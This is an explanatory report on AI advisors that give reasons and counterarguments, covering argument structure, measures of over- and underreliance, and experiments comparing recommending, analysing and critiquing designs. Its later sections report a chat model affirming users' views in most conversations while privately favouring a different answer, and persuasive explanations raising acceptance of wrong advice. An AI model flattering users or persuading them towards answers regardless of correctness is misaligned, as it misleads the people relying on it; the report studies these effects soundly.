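# AI advisors that give reasons and counterarguments for their answers

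## What it means for an AI advisor to justify its answer

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an answer or an action to a person, who then makes the final decision. The advice may concern a loan, a diagnosis, a holiday or a line of code. Some advisors give only a bare answer, without reasons, while others can defend their answer by giving reasons, naming the most important point against it, and replying to that point. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such defences very easy to produce. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that these models readily explain their answers in agreeable prose, with no guarantee that the answer is correct or that the explanation reflects how the model reached it.

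Suppose a homeowner asks an advisor whether to fix the mortgage rate for five years, and the advisor says yes. Asked why, it gives two reasons: the household could not afford a large rise in payments, and the fixed rate costs only slightly more than the variable one. The owner then asks for the best objection. The advisor says the owner may move within two years and would then pay an early repayment charge, which is a fee for leaving a fixed deal before it ends. It replies to this objection that the owner can transfer the loan to a new home. It also gives a weaker objection, that rates may fall.

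A competent mortgage broker might give much the same answer. Whether that answer helps the owner decide better than a bare "yes" would is a separate question, and we need to define some terms to ask it properly.

### The parts of the argument

The usual labels for the parts of an argument come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. His book *The Uses of Argument* (1958) divided an argument into six parts, rather than the premises and conclusion of formal logic. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) introduces the parts through the questions they answer. When someone claims that Harry is a British subject, a listener can ask, "What have you got to go on?" The answer, that Harry was born in Bermuda, is the datum, which Toulmin later called the grounds. If the listener then asks, "How do you get there?", the answer is the warrant, that people born in Bermuda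 are generally British subjects. If the listener doubts the warrant, the speaker can cite the nationality statutes as backing. The word "presumably" is the qualifier on the claim, and the rebuttal lists the exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

The mortgage conversation fits the same scheme, with some gaps.

| Toulmin's part | Its job | In the mortgage conversation |
|---|---|---|
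| Claim | The assertion to defend | Fix the rate for five years |
| Grounds | The facts it rests on | The budget could not absorb a large rise; the fixed rate costs only slightly more |
| Warrant | The general rule leading from grounds to claim | Households should pay a small premium to avoid a loss they cannot afford (unstated) |
| Backing | Support for the rule | Perhaps figures on missed payments after past rate rises (unstated) |
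| Qualifier | How firmly the claim holds | "Probably" (unstated; the advisor gave a flat yes) |
| Rebuttal | The exception that would defeat the claim | Unless the owner moves within two years and pays the charge |

Gaps like these are normal. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, tried Toulmin's scheme on 40 comments and forum posts about schooling before labelling a larger set. They found no qualifiers and almost no warrants, so they dropped both parts. A missing warrant matters more in an advisor's answer than in a forum post, because a user can accept every fact and still reject the rule that links them to the answer. An owner who likes risk might agree about the budget and the price but still prefer to gamble. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe *GroundWork*, a system in which people and language models edit Toulmin-style arguments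 together. They say one reason to keep the parts separate is that it makes disagreement more specific.

Toulmin uses "rebuttal" to mean an exception to the claim. This report uses the word in its ordinary sense, a reply to an objection, so the rebuttal here is the advisor's point that the owner can transfer the loan. The possible move and its charge, which Toulmin would call a rebuttal, are here a counterargument, a consideration that counts against the recommendation.

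Toulmin's six-part model has no separate part for replies to rebuttals. He did observe, in a passage Verheij quotes, that the fact that Harry's parents were not aliens sets aside one possible rebuttal and so tends to confirm the presumption. The transferable loan also sets aside a rebuttal. Habernal and Gurevych found such replies often enough in real arguments to add a part for them, called "refutation". Their annotators had great trouble identifying it. In comments and forum posts, agreement was 0.08 for refutations and 0.59 for claims, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is partly because web prose is untidy, and an advisor could simply label its reply as a reply.

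An exception may only switch off the warrant, or it may also support the opposite conclusion. Bex and Prakken note in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic* that Toulmin's examples support both readings, and they adopt the first for their formal version. The objection about moving does both. If the owner sells after two years, the premium no longer buys five years of safety, and the charge is itself a reason against fixing. The objection that rates may fall does not switch off the warrant, because a household that cannot absorb a rise is still at risk from one. This is one reason to consider it the weaker objection, though some formal methods would also give each objection a numerical strength.

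### Three aims that look alike

Toulmin's scheme shows how reasons fit together but not what purpose they serve. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system made it. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), builders of early expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, first had them recite their knowledge and turned to justifications when that proved inadequate. The review also warns that justification can become persuasion.

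*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) distinguishes the purposes designers have had for explanations. Transparency means showing how the system arrived at its recommendation. Effectiveness means helping users assess whether the recommended option suits them. Persuasiveness is the capacity to nudge users in a certain direction, and it can conflict with effectiveness. The survey *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) says that persuasion generally serves the provider's interest, such as that of a seller on a shopping site. An explanation can serve that aim whether or not it honestly reflects the model.

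The three can occur separately, as small changes to the mortgage case show. Suppose the lender does not in fact allow transfers. The advisor's rebuttal is just as persuasive, but the owner could judge the advice better without it, unless it prompts them to check the contract. Or suppose the loan is transferable, but the model recommended fixing mainly because the owner's wording leaned that way, and it composed the two reasons afterwards. The reasons then lack faithfulness, the match between stated reasons and what actually produced the answer, though they could still be true, relevant and useful to the owner. A complete record of the model's internal arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would not help anyone arrange a mortgage.

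Users do not reliably distinguish a record of how an AI reached its answer from an argument for that answer. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates AI answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One group also saw the raw reasoning trace, the text that the answering model, DeepSeek R1, generated while working out the answer. Another group saw an explanation in favour of the answer, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. Asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, participants rated the explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases and the trace in 56.5%. Yet the explanation could not be a record of R1's work, because V3 wrote it. The trace may not be an accurate record either. Participants were probably rating the clarity of the prose.

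Explanations can persuade people even when nobody intends them to. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people judged news articles with the help of explanations from a GPT model, which the researchers had not designed to persuade. Participants still sided with the explanations, and their confidence rose even when the AI's verdict differed from the reference label. A designer who wants only to inform may therefore persuade by accident, and has to measure the effect to find out.

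### Trust, reliance and understanding

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the advisor will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, whether the user acts on the advice. An owner who distrusts the advisor may still follow its advice because the lender's offer expires tonight. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

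Two recent experiments show that people can value explanations without acting on the advice any differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations as more helpful than no explanation by about half a standard deviation, but their overreliance did not differ detectably (p = .307). In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed the explanations, and four of them linked explanations to higher trust and a greater willingness to act on the advice, but the acceptance rate did not change significantly. Eye-tracking showed that participants looked longer at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about, which the study interprets as reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. The prototype test cannot rule out a small effect on acceptance, but the shift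 in attention casts some doubt on the hope that giving reasons encourages checking.

Reliance alone is also a poor measure of success, because people can come to rely more on good and bad advice alike. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased average reliance on the AI, but reliance rose at least as much for inaccurate predictions as for accurate ones, and decisions became no more accurate. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with persuasive explanations than with the prediction alone.

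Understanding is harder to define, because it can mean knowing how the system works or knowing why the answer is right, and a user may have one without the other. Four of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review measured understanding, and such measures mostly rely on users rating their own. The exam-problem result above is a reason to distrust these ratings. A better test is to have users apply the explanation. For example, the mortgage owner who has understood the advice can say what would reverse it, such as a likely move within two years combined with a loan that does not transfer.

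### Counting good and bad reliance

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures in the use of automation, misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) matches these to today's overreliance and underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. It adds that researchers have studied underreliance less, though it can do as much harm. Calculating a rate for either one requires choosing a denominator.

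Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user accepts 72 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Underreliance | right answers rejected ÷ all right answers | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 12 ÷ 84 = 14% |
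| Correct judgements | (right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all answers | (72 + 8) ÷ 100 = 80% |

The user in the last row has an accuracy of 80%, but so would a user who accepted everything without reading it. Their overreliance differs, at 60% for the first user and 100% for the second.

False trust is Palod and colleagues' measure, the chance that an answer the user has accepted is wrong. It depends on the advisor as well as the user. Write *p* for the share of answers that are right, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance:

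false trust = (1 − *p*)*o* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*o* + *p*(1 − *u*)]

With *p* at 0.8, this gives the 14% above. If a user with the same habits had an advisor that was right half the time, false trust would be 40%. If the advisor was right 95% of the time, it would be about 3%. A low figure may therefore reflect a discerning user or just a good advisor, so a comparison between two designs is fair only if the advisor is equally accurate in both.

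False trust and overreliance can move in opposite directions. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, which argues only for the advisor's answer, they accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Overreliance therefore rose by about four points, but false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because acceptance of right answers rose more. The paper's introduction describes such explanations as increasing false trust over the baseline, which contradicts its own formula and results. The rise in overreliance is also weak evidence of an effect, because each group had 25 people who each saw four wrong answers, so four points is about four judgements.

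Published rates also differ in their denominators. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divide by the number of cases in which the user at first disagreed with the AI, so the experiment must record the user's own answer before showing the advice. Suppose the user in the worked example at first disagrees with the advisor on 30 yes-or-no questions, and the advisor is wrong on 14 of them and right on 16. The user switches to the advisor's answer on 6 of the 14 and 8 of the 16. The final decisions are the same as in the table, but overreliance is now 6 ÷ 30, or 20%, and underreliance is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%. Underreliance is now the higher rate, the reverse of the earlier result.

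The user's first answer is still worth recording, because an owner who had already decided to fix before hearing the advisor agree has not relied on the advice. Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which 10 of the 22 reviewed experiments use, exclude such cases. They track how often users who start out wrong switch to correct advice (here 8 of 16) and how often users who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice (8 of 14).

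All of these formulas require a known correct answer, and the mortgage question has none when the owner asks it. If rates fall next year, fixing the rate will have cost the owner money, but it may still have been sound advice for a household that could not risk a rise. Experimenters therefore prefer exam problems and similar tasks with known answers, and their percentages apply only loosely to advice about an uncertain future.

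## Whether to open with a recommendation

The advisor in the mortgage example opened with its recommendation and gave reasons only when the owner asked. It could have opened in several other ways.

| Opening | What the advisor says | What the owner must say first |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Fix the rate for five years." | Only the question |
| Analysis | The points for and against fixing, and for and against a variable rate, with no verdict | Only the question |
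| Challenge | "A variable rate could leave you with payments you cannot afford." | A preferred option |
| Feedback on reasoning | "You have allowed for the early repayment charge, but not for the chance to transfer the loan." | A preferred option and the reasons for it |

An advisor can challenge the owner's view or comment on their reasoning only after hearing it, so the owner has to speak first. If the advisor's first contribution is a recommendation or an analysis, the designer can choose who speaks first.

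### Who speaks first

The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency for people's final judgement to stay close to the first answer they meet. An owner who first hears "fix" may look only for reasons to fix. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) calls this narrow search fixation and suggests that recommendations encourage it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from interviews with 21 people who had used an AI investment assistant. One said he had followed its recommendations "without thinking too much about it".

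The obvious remedy is to have the user answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that hold back advice to make people think. The user's answer can also give the advisor information it needs, as when an owner says "variable, because we may move."

But people also anchor on their own answers. Some of the investors had worked out a full plan before asking for feedback, and tended to stick to it. One admitted that useful information then looks like noise. Investors who were still making up their minds reported getting more from the same assistant. This suggests asking the owner for a rough view and a reason or two, not a finished plan. However, the evidence is a handful of interviews, and Reicherts and colleagues did not deliberately vary the timing. Speaking first also exposes the user to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree whether or not the user is right.

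### Evaluative AI

Miller thinks the advisor should usually not recommend anything. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. Miller thinks most AI advisors resemble Bluster, and he calls the design that resembles Prudence "evaluative AI".

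His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. When the doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the shape is asymmetric, the lesion itches, and its colour changed recently). The doctor can do the same for the other diagnoses, compare any two, and decide. An ordinary explanation would give reasons for one diagnosis and against the rest, so a doctor who doubted it would learn nothing about why another might be right.

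Miller argues that advice without a recommendation fits the way good decision makers already work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for testing conclusions, but less clearly one against recommendations, since a doctor could treat the advisor's recommendation as the conclusion to test. Miller's case therefore also depends on people rarely testing a machine's conclusions. He cites several experiments in which people paid little attention to recommendations or explanations, but notes that most of these experiments used members of the public making low-stakes decisions.

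He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than checking one. He proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an advisor that scores each finding by its "weight of evidence", the logarithm of how many times more likely the finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Findings that support the hypothesis score above zero and findings that oppose it score below. In their experiments, people who saw this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got recommendations, though underreliance rose slightly.

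### The case for stating a view

A recommendation saves the user effort, which matters because most decisions are not worth an afternoon's thought. It also makes the advisor easier to hold to account. If an advisor tells a thousand households to fix their mortgage rate, a regulator can compare that advice with what a good broker would have said. An advisor that only lists considerations gives the regulator much less to check, and its maker can always reply that the customer made the decision.

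An advisor that withholds its recommendation still influences the decision. Miller's skin tool rules out four diagnoses before the doctor begins and selects the evidence for the other three. A doctor can at least see a stated recommendation and challenge it.

The argument I would put most weight on, if the advisor is any good, is that its verdict is itself evidence.

 

Take a question with two possible answers. Let *h* be the user's accuracy when working alone and *a* the advisor's, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the chance that the advisor is the one who is right is

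*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

For a user who is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Advisor's accuracy | If they agree, chance the shared answer is right | If they disagree, chance the advisor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 69% |
| 65% | 88% | 32% |

A user should usually switch when a more accurate advisor disagrees, and hold firm when a less accurate one does. Agreement from the less accurate advisor is still mildly reassuring. The user loses this information if the advisor hides its verdict or objects to every choice, good or bad. The advice to switch or hold firm assumes that the user knows roughly how accurate the advisor is. If the user and advisor tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

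### Recommender, analyser and devil's advocate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, ran an experiment with the same accuracies. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task on which people in a pilot scored about 80%. Participants worked with an AI that was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and they knew which. The AI played one of three roles:

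- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely, without choosing between them.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice and pointed to an alternative, even when the model agreed with the participant.

Everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's contribution, so the experiment compares roles and not the order of speaking.

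When the AI was 90% accurate, people using the recommender were more accurate than people using the analyser (p < .001) or the devil's advocate (p < .05). When it was 65% accurate, the analyser group scored highest, but only its lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant (p < .001). The reason to prefer the analyser to a weak recommender is therefore that people overrelied on it less (p < .001). They also overrelied less on the devil's advocate than on the recommender (p < .05).

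This is roughly the result we would expect from the accuracy figures. Someone who always copied the 90% accurate AI would score ten points higher than the average person working alone, while someone who always copied the 65% accurate AI would score fifteen points lower. A clear recommendation makes copying easy, which helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate.

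The devil's advocate did worse than its reputation among human committees might suggest. It led to more underreliance, probably because it made people doubt correct answers, and participants were reluctant to keep using it at either level of accuracy. With the 90%-accurate AI, it led to less overreliance than the analyser (p < .01), but that AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, and each group had only about 23 people. Ma and colleagues also counted any wrong final answer on those items as overreliance, even if it differed from the AI's.

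One proposal is for an advisor to give a recommendation when it is confident and only an analysis when it is not. This seems sensible if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Users would probably learn that a missing recommendation means the advisor is unsure, which is useful to know.

### Feedback on the user's own reasoning

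Reicherts and colleagues tested a less combative way of responding to the user. Their 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. In one round, an assistant called RecommendAI told them which funds to add or remove. In another, they wrote out their plan and reasons, and ExtendAI returned the text with comments inserted, such as a warning that two funds overlapped. ExtendAI was instructed to avoid recommending specific funds, but it occasionally did so in testing. Both assistants used the language model GPT-4o, and about half the participants started with each.

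| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the round | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, but the evidence is thin. The gain in the number of countries varied widely between participants (the standard deviations were 4.2 and 5.9), RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading money across sectors, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The gap between confidence and later satisfaction is more interesting because it suggests that people who took recommendations understood the risks less well than they thought. It may also mean that they blamed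 the assistant when the portfolio did badly.

People can mistake feedback for approval. One investor noticed that he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy. Others wanted ideas from outside their own plans, which RecommendAI was better at supplying.

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, made the feedback much more exact. Their participants judged whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, using eight facts about it. Each participant chose a price band, picked the facts that supported the choice, and said how confident they were. A statistical model then worked out how probable that band was given only those facts, and recalculated after adding each fact the person had left out:

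change = P(band | chosen facts + new fact) − P(band | chosen facts)

Suppose someone chooses "high" because of a large living area and two fireplaces, and the model estimates a 60% probability of "high" from those facts alone. Adding the poor kitchen lowers it to 48%. Because the drop exceeds the system's four-point threshold, the system asks how the kitchen would change the person's confidence. It shows the model's figure only after the person answers, along with how often similar houses in the training data fell into that band. The system also looks for chosen facts that weaken the person's case and for the best case for a different band, but it never shows the model's own answer.

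The study divided 402 participants into four groups, which used the critical-thinking system, a recommender, an analyser or no AI. People with the recommender or the analyser were more accurate than people working alone. People with the critical-thinking system were not significantly more or less accurate than any other group. They agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often than the recommender group did (54.3% against 67.0%), but they also rejected more of its right ones (28.1% against 20.2%).

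The model was right on eight of the ten assisted tasks. On average, people using the critical-thinking system agreed with about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions and 0.63 fewer right ones than people in the recommender group. Of the predictions people agreed with, 17% were wrong in the recommender group and 16% in the critical-thinking group. The critique mostly made people agree with the model less often, and hardly improved their choice of when to agree. If the rates of agreement stayed the same, the critical-thinking system would produce more correct answers than the recommender only with a model that was right less than about 62% of the time, even assuming that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction went on to find the right answer. People using the critical-thinking system also never saw the model's prediction, so some of their agreement with it must be coincidence.

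Participants also rated the critique more mentally demanding than the recommender (3.9 out of 5, against 3.3), and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer said they would have preferred direct recommendations. By contrast, when Miller asked an audience of over 100 people to choose between his two imaginary friends, only three picked Bluster. His audience was choosing between descriptions, while Tian and colleagues' participants had just worked through ten rounds of questions. Overreliance fell only in some groups, including people with a degree and people who knew the housing market better, so a system like this may suit professionals more than the general public.

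### When no answer is correct

Where a question has no known right answer, as with the mortgage, an advisor's accuracy cannot settle whether it should give a verdict.

OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version lists human agency among its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's reasoning, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that a model that only seeks immediate approval is least useful where people most need help, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own and risks paternalism. The model may therefore point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them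 reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and not be sycophantic, according to the headings listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The objectivity rule was a user-level default, which a user can explicitly override. In the terms used above, the model would start as an analyser and the user could ask for something else. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more.

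An experiment from November 2026 shows how a model can state opinions freely and still add little of its own. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. The 572 participants included the human advisors.

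The model behaved much more like an advisor than the humans did. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with the humans' 64.5, and named an amount in 63.9% of chats, compared with 33.3%. It also had about ten times the odds of justifying its recommendation. People found its advice far more convincing, by 0.91 standard deviations, and rated it more trustworthy. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was significant. The evidence that the model had no effect compared with no advice is weak, since the data were only 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one.

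The model and the human advisors suggested almost the same amount when they named one, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. This partly explains why the two kinds of advice had similar results, though not why neither raised donations towards the suggested figure. But when the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they cast it as the participant or as the advisor. Maier and colleagues conclude that in conversation the model accommodated the user's perspective. It affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors.

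Models can still change how much people give. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI told to raise donations got people to give away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. The model in the lottery experiment was told only to discuss the decision.

The lottery result is a reason for an advisor to be careful about speaking first when someone wants a second opinion. If the model had given its figure of £97 before the user said anything, the user would have got an independent view but also a very high anchor.

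## Giving supporting reasons

After the advisor says "fix", the owner will probably ask why. Builders of expert systems faced this question in the 1970s, and the kinds of answer they developed are still useful for classifying the reasons a chatbot gives.

### Trace, justification and strategy

MYCIN was a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on infections. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a MYCIN developer added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, and the team realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. A later version let the doctor type WHY repeatedly to climb the chain of rules towards the program's overall goal, or HOW to go back down. A record of the rules a program has applied is called a trace.

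A trace does not include the reasons a rule is true. The MYCIN team attributed many of the program's poor answers to this omission, which mattered most in teaching, because students did not already know the rules. Expert-system researchers called an explanation of why a rule is true a "justification", a narrower sense of the word than usual. A strategy explanation describes the overall plan, such as what the program tried to settle first. NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, worked largely from general rules for conducting a diagnosis.

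| Kind | The owner asks | The mortgage advisor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which rules did you apply? | "I recommend fixing when a likely rise would exceed your spare income and the fixed deal costs under £50 a month extra. A rise could cost you £300, you have £250 to spare, and the deal costs £30 extra." |
| Justification | Why is that a good rule? | "People who cannot meet their payments can lose their home, and £30 a month is a fair price for avoiding that." |
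| Strategy | How did you go about it? | "I ruled out deals that could become unaffordable, compared the cost of the rest, and then checked whether you might need to leave early." |

Each answer helps the owner catch a different mistake. The trace would expose an outdated income figure. The justification gives an owner with generous parents a reason to reject the rule. The strategy shows that the advisor never considered a smaller loan. In Toulmin's terms, the trace contains the grounds and the warrant, and the justification is the backing. His scheme has no part for strategy, which concerns how the advisor looked for an answer rather than why the answer holds.

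A language model has no such list of rules to read out, so when asked why it gave an answer, it writes an explanation that may resemble any of the three types. Whether that explanation reflects how the model reached the answer is a separate question. Usually the model gives reasons for thinking the answer is correct, so the research on justification is the most relevant to chatbots.

### Why reasons persuade

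*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared how much the three kinds of explanation changed people's minds. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system. Explanations made its advice more acceptable to them, and justification changed their attitudes most. Perhaps a trace showed them only that the program had followed its rules, which they would have assumed anyway.

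Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields, such as mortgage advice, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But users in these fields are also the least able to notice when a persuasive justification supports a bad answer. The auditors' attitudes show whether they believed the system, but don't establish whether that belief was warranted.

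Acceptance was a natural goal at the time. The MYCIN researchers surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. They also argued that doctors must understand a recommendation, and must sometimes be persuaded of it, because they carry the moral and legal responsibility for treatment. Persuasion is reasonable if the recommendation is right, but explaining a claim tends to make it seem likelier whether or not it is true, which psychologists call the explanation effect.

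The review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. It suggests that they temporarily assume the claim and see how well it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they weigh the evidence differently, search for different information and neglect the alternatives. An owner who works through the reasons for fixing spends a few minutes looking at the household's finances as if fixing were right.

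People in those studies produced the explanations themselves, but an advisor's user receives them. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) tested the effect of receiving one. In the first experiment, 130 people read five claims, such as that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. About half also read explanations. The one for the Black Death claim said that people avoided the infected, stayed at home and, if they could afford it, fled to the country. This describes how quarantine might work but hardly shows that it ended the plague. Average confidence in the claims was 70.0 out of 100 with explanations and 58.9 without.

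In later experiments the claims came from a speaker in a dialogue, and giving an explanation also made the speaker seem more reliable. In the largest experiment, with 959 participants, an explanation raised participants' confidence by 11.3 points when the speaker was a layperson, such as a high-school student, and by 5.2 points when the speaker was an expert. A layperson who explained the claim was almost as convincing as an expert who did not (60.3 against 64.8).

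It is often sensible to believe people more when they can explain themselves, because they usually know more than people who cannot. How far an explanation should move a listener depends on how much more often explanations of that quality accompany right answers than wrong ones:

odds after = odds before × [P(explanation this good | answer right) ÷ P(explanation this good | answer wrong)]

Suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If it can find convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, then convincing reasons double the odds that an answer is right to 8 to 1, or 89%. If it can find them for 90% of its wrong answers too, the chance stays at 80%. A language model that can argue fluently for either side is close to this second case, so trusting answers that come with convincing reasons may mislead people here, even though it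 works fairly well with human advisors.

### What happens to right and wrong advice

An explanation that only makes people agree more can still improve their decisions. Take yes-or-no questions, and let *p* be the share of the advisor's answers that are right. If an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by *r* and of wrong answers by *w*, then

change in accuracy = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *w*

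If people follow both correct and incorrect advice ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by six points when the advisor is right 80% of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by two points when it is right 40% of the time. People can therefore make better decisions without being any better at telling good advice from bad.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that much of the earlier evidence for explanations was weak, because the AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people with the AI's help were right 74.6% of the time, which was better than people alone (51.1%) but worse than the AI alone (87.0%).

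Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT questions.

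Seeing the AI's answer helped people. On beer reviews, people who saw the answer and the AI's confidence in it were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference to accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and the LSAT, people shown these explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people did about 5% better with explanations when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

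Later findings are mostly similar. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations often failed to improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction alone achieved, and adds that persuasive explanations made people slower. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice based on more than one kind of data. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007), but the share of wrong advice they overrode did not detectably change (40.0% to 37.7%, p = .515). The overall score for appropriate reliance rose, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

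### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with explanations from a language model. The researchers gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, one paragraph for each answer, after the researchers asked it why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct. Some answers also came with three clickable sources.

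| | Bare answer | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy if 80% of answers had been right | 58.1% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 68.5% |

The last two rows are calculations from the first two, and the bottom row assumes people would have treated a better advisor the same way. People agreed more with the wrong bare answers than with the right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

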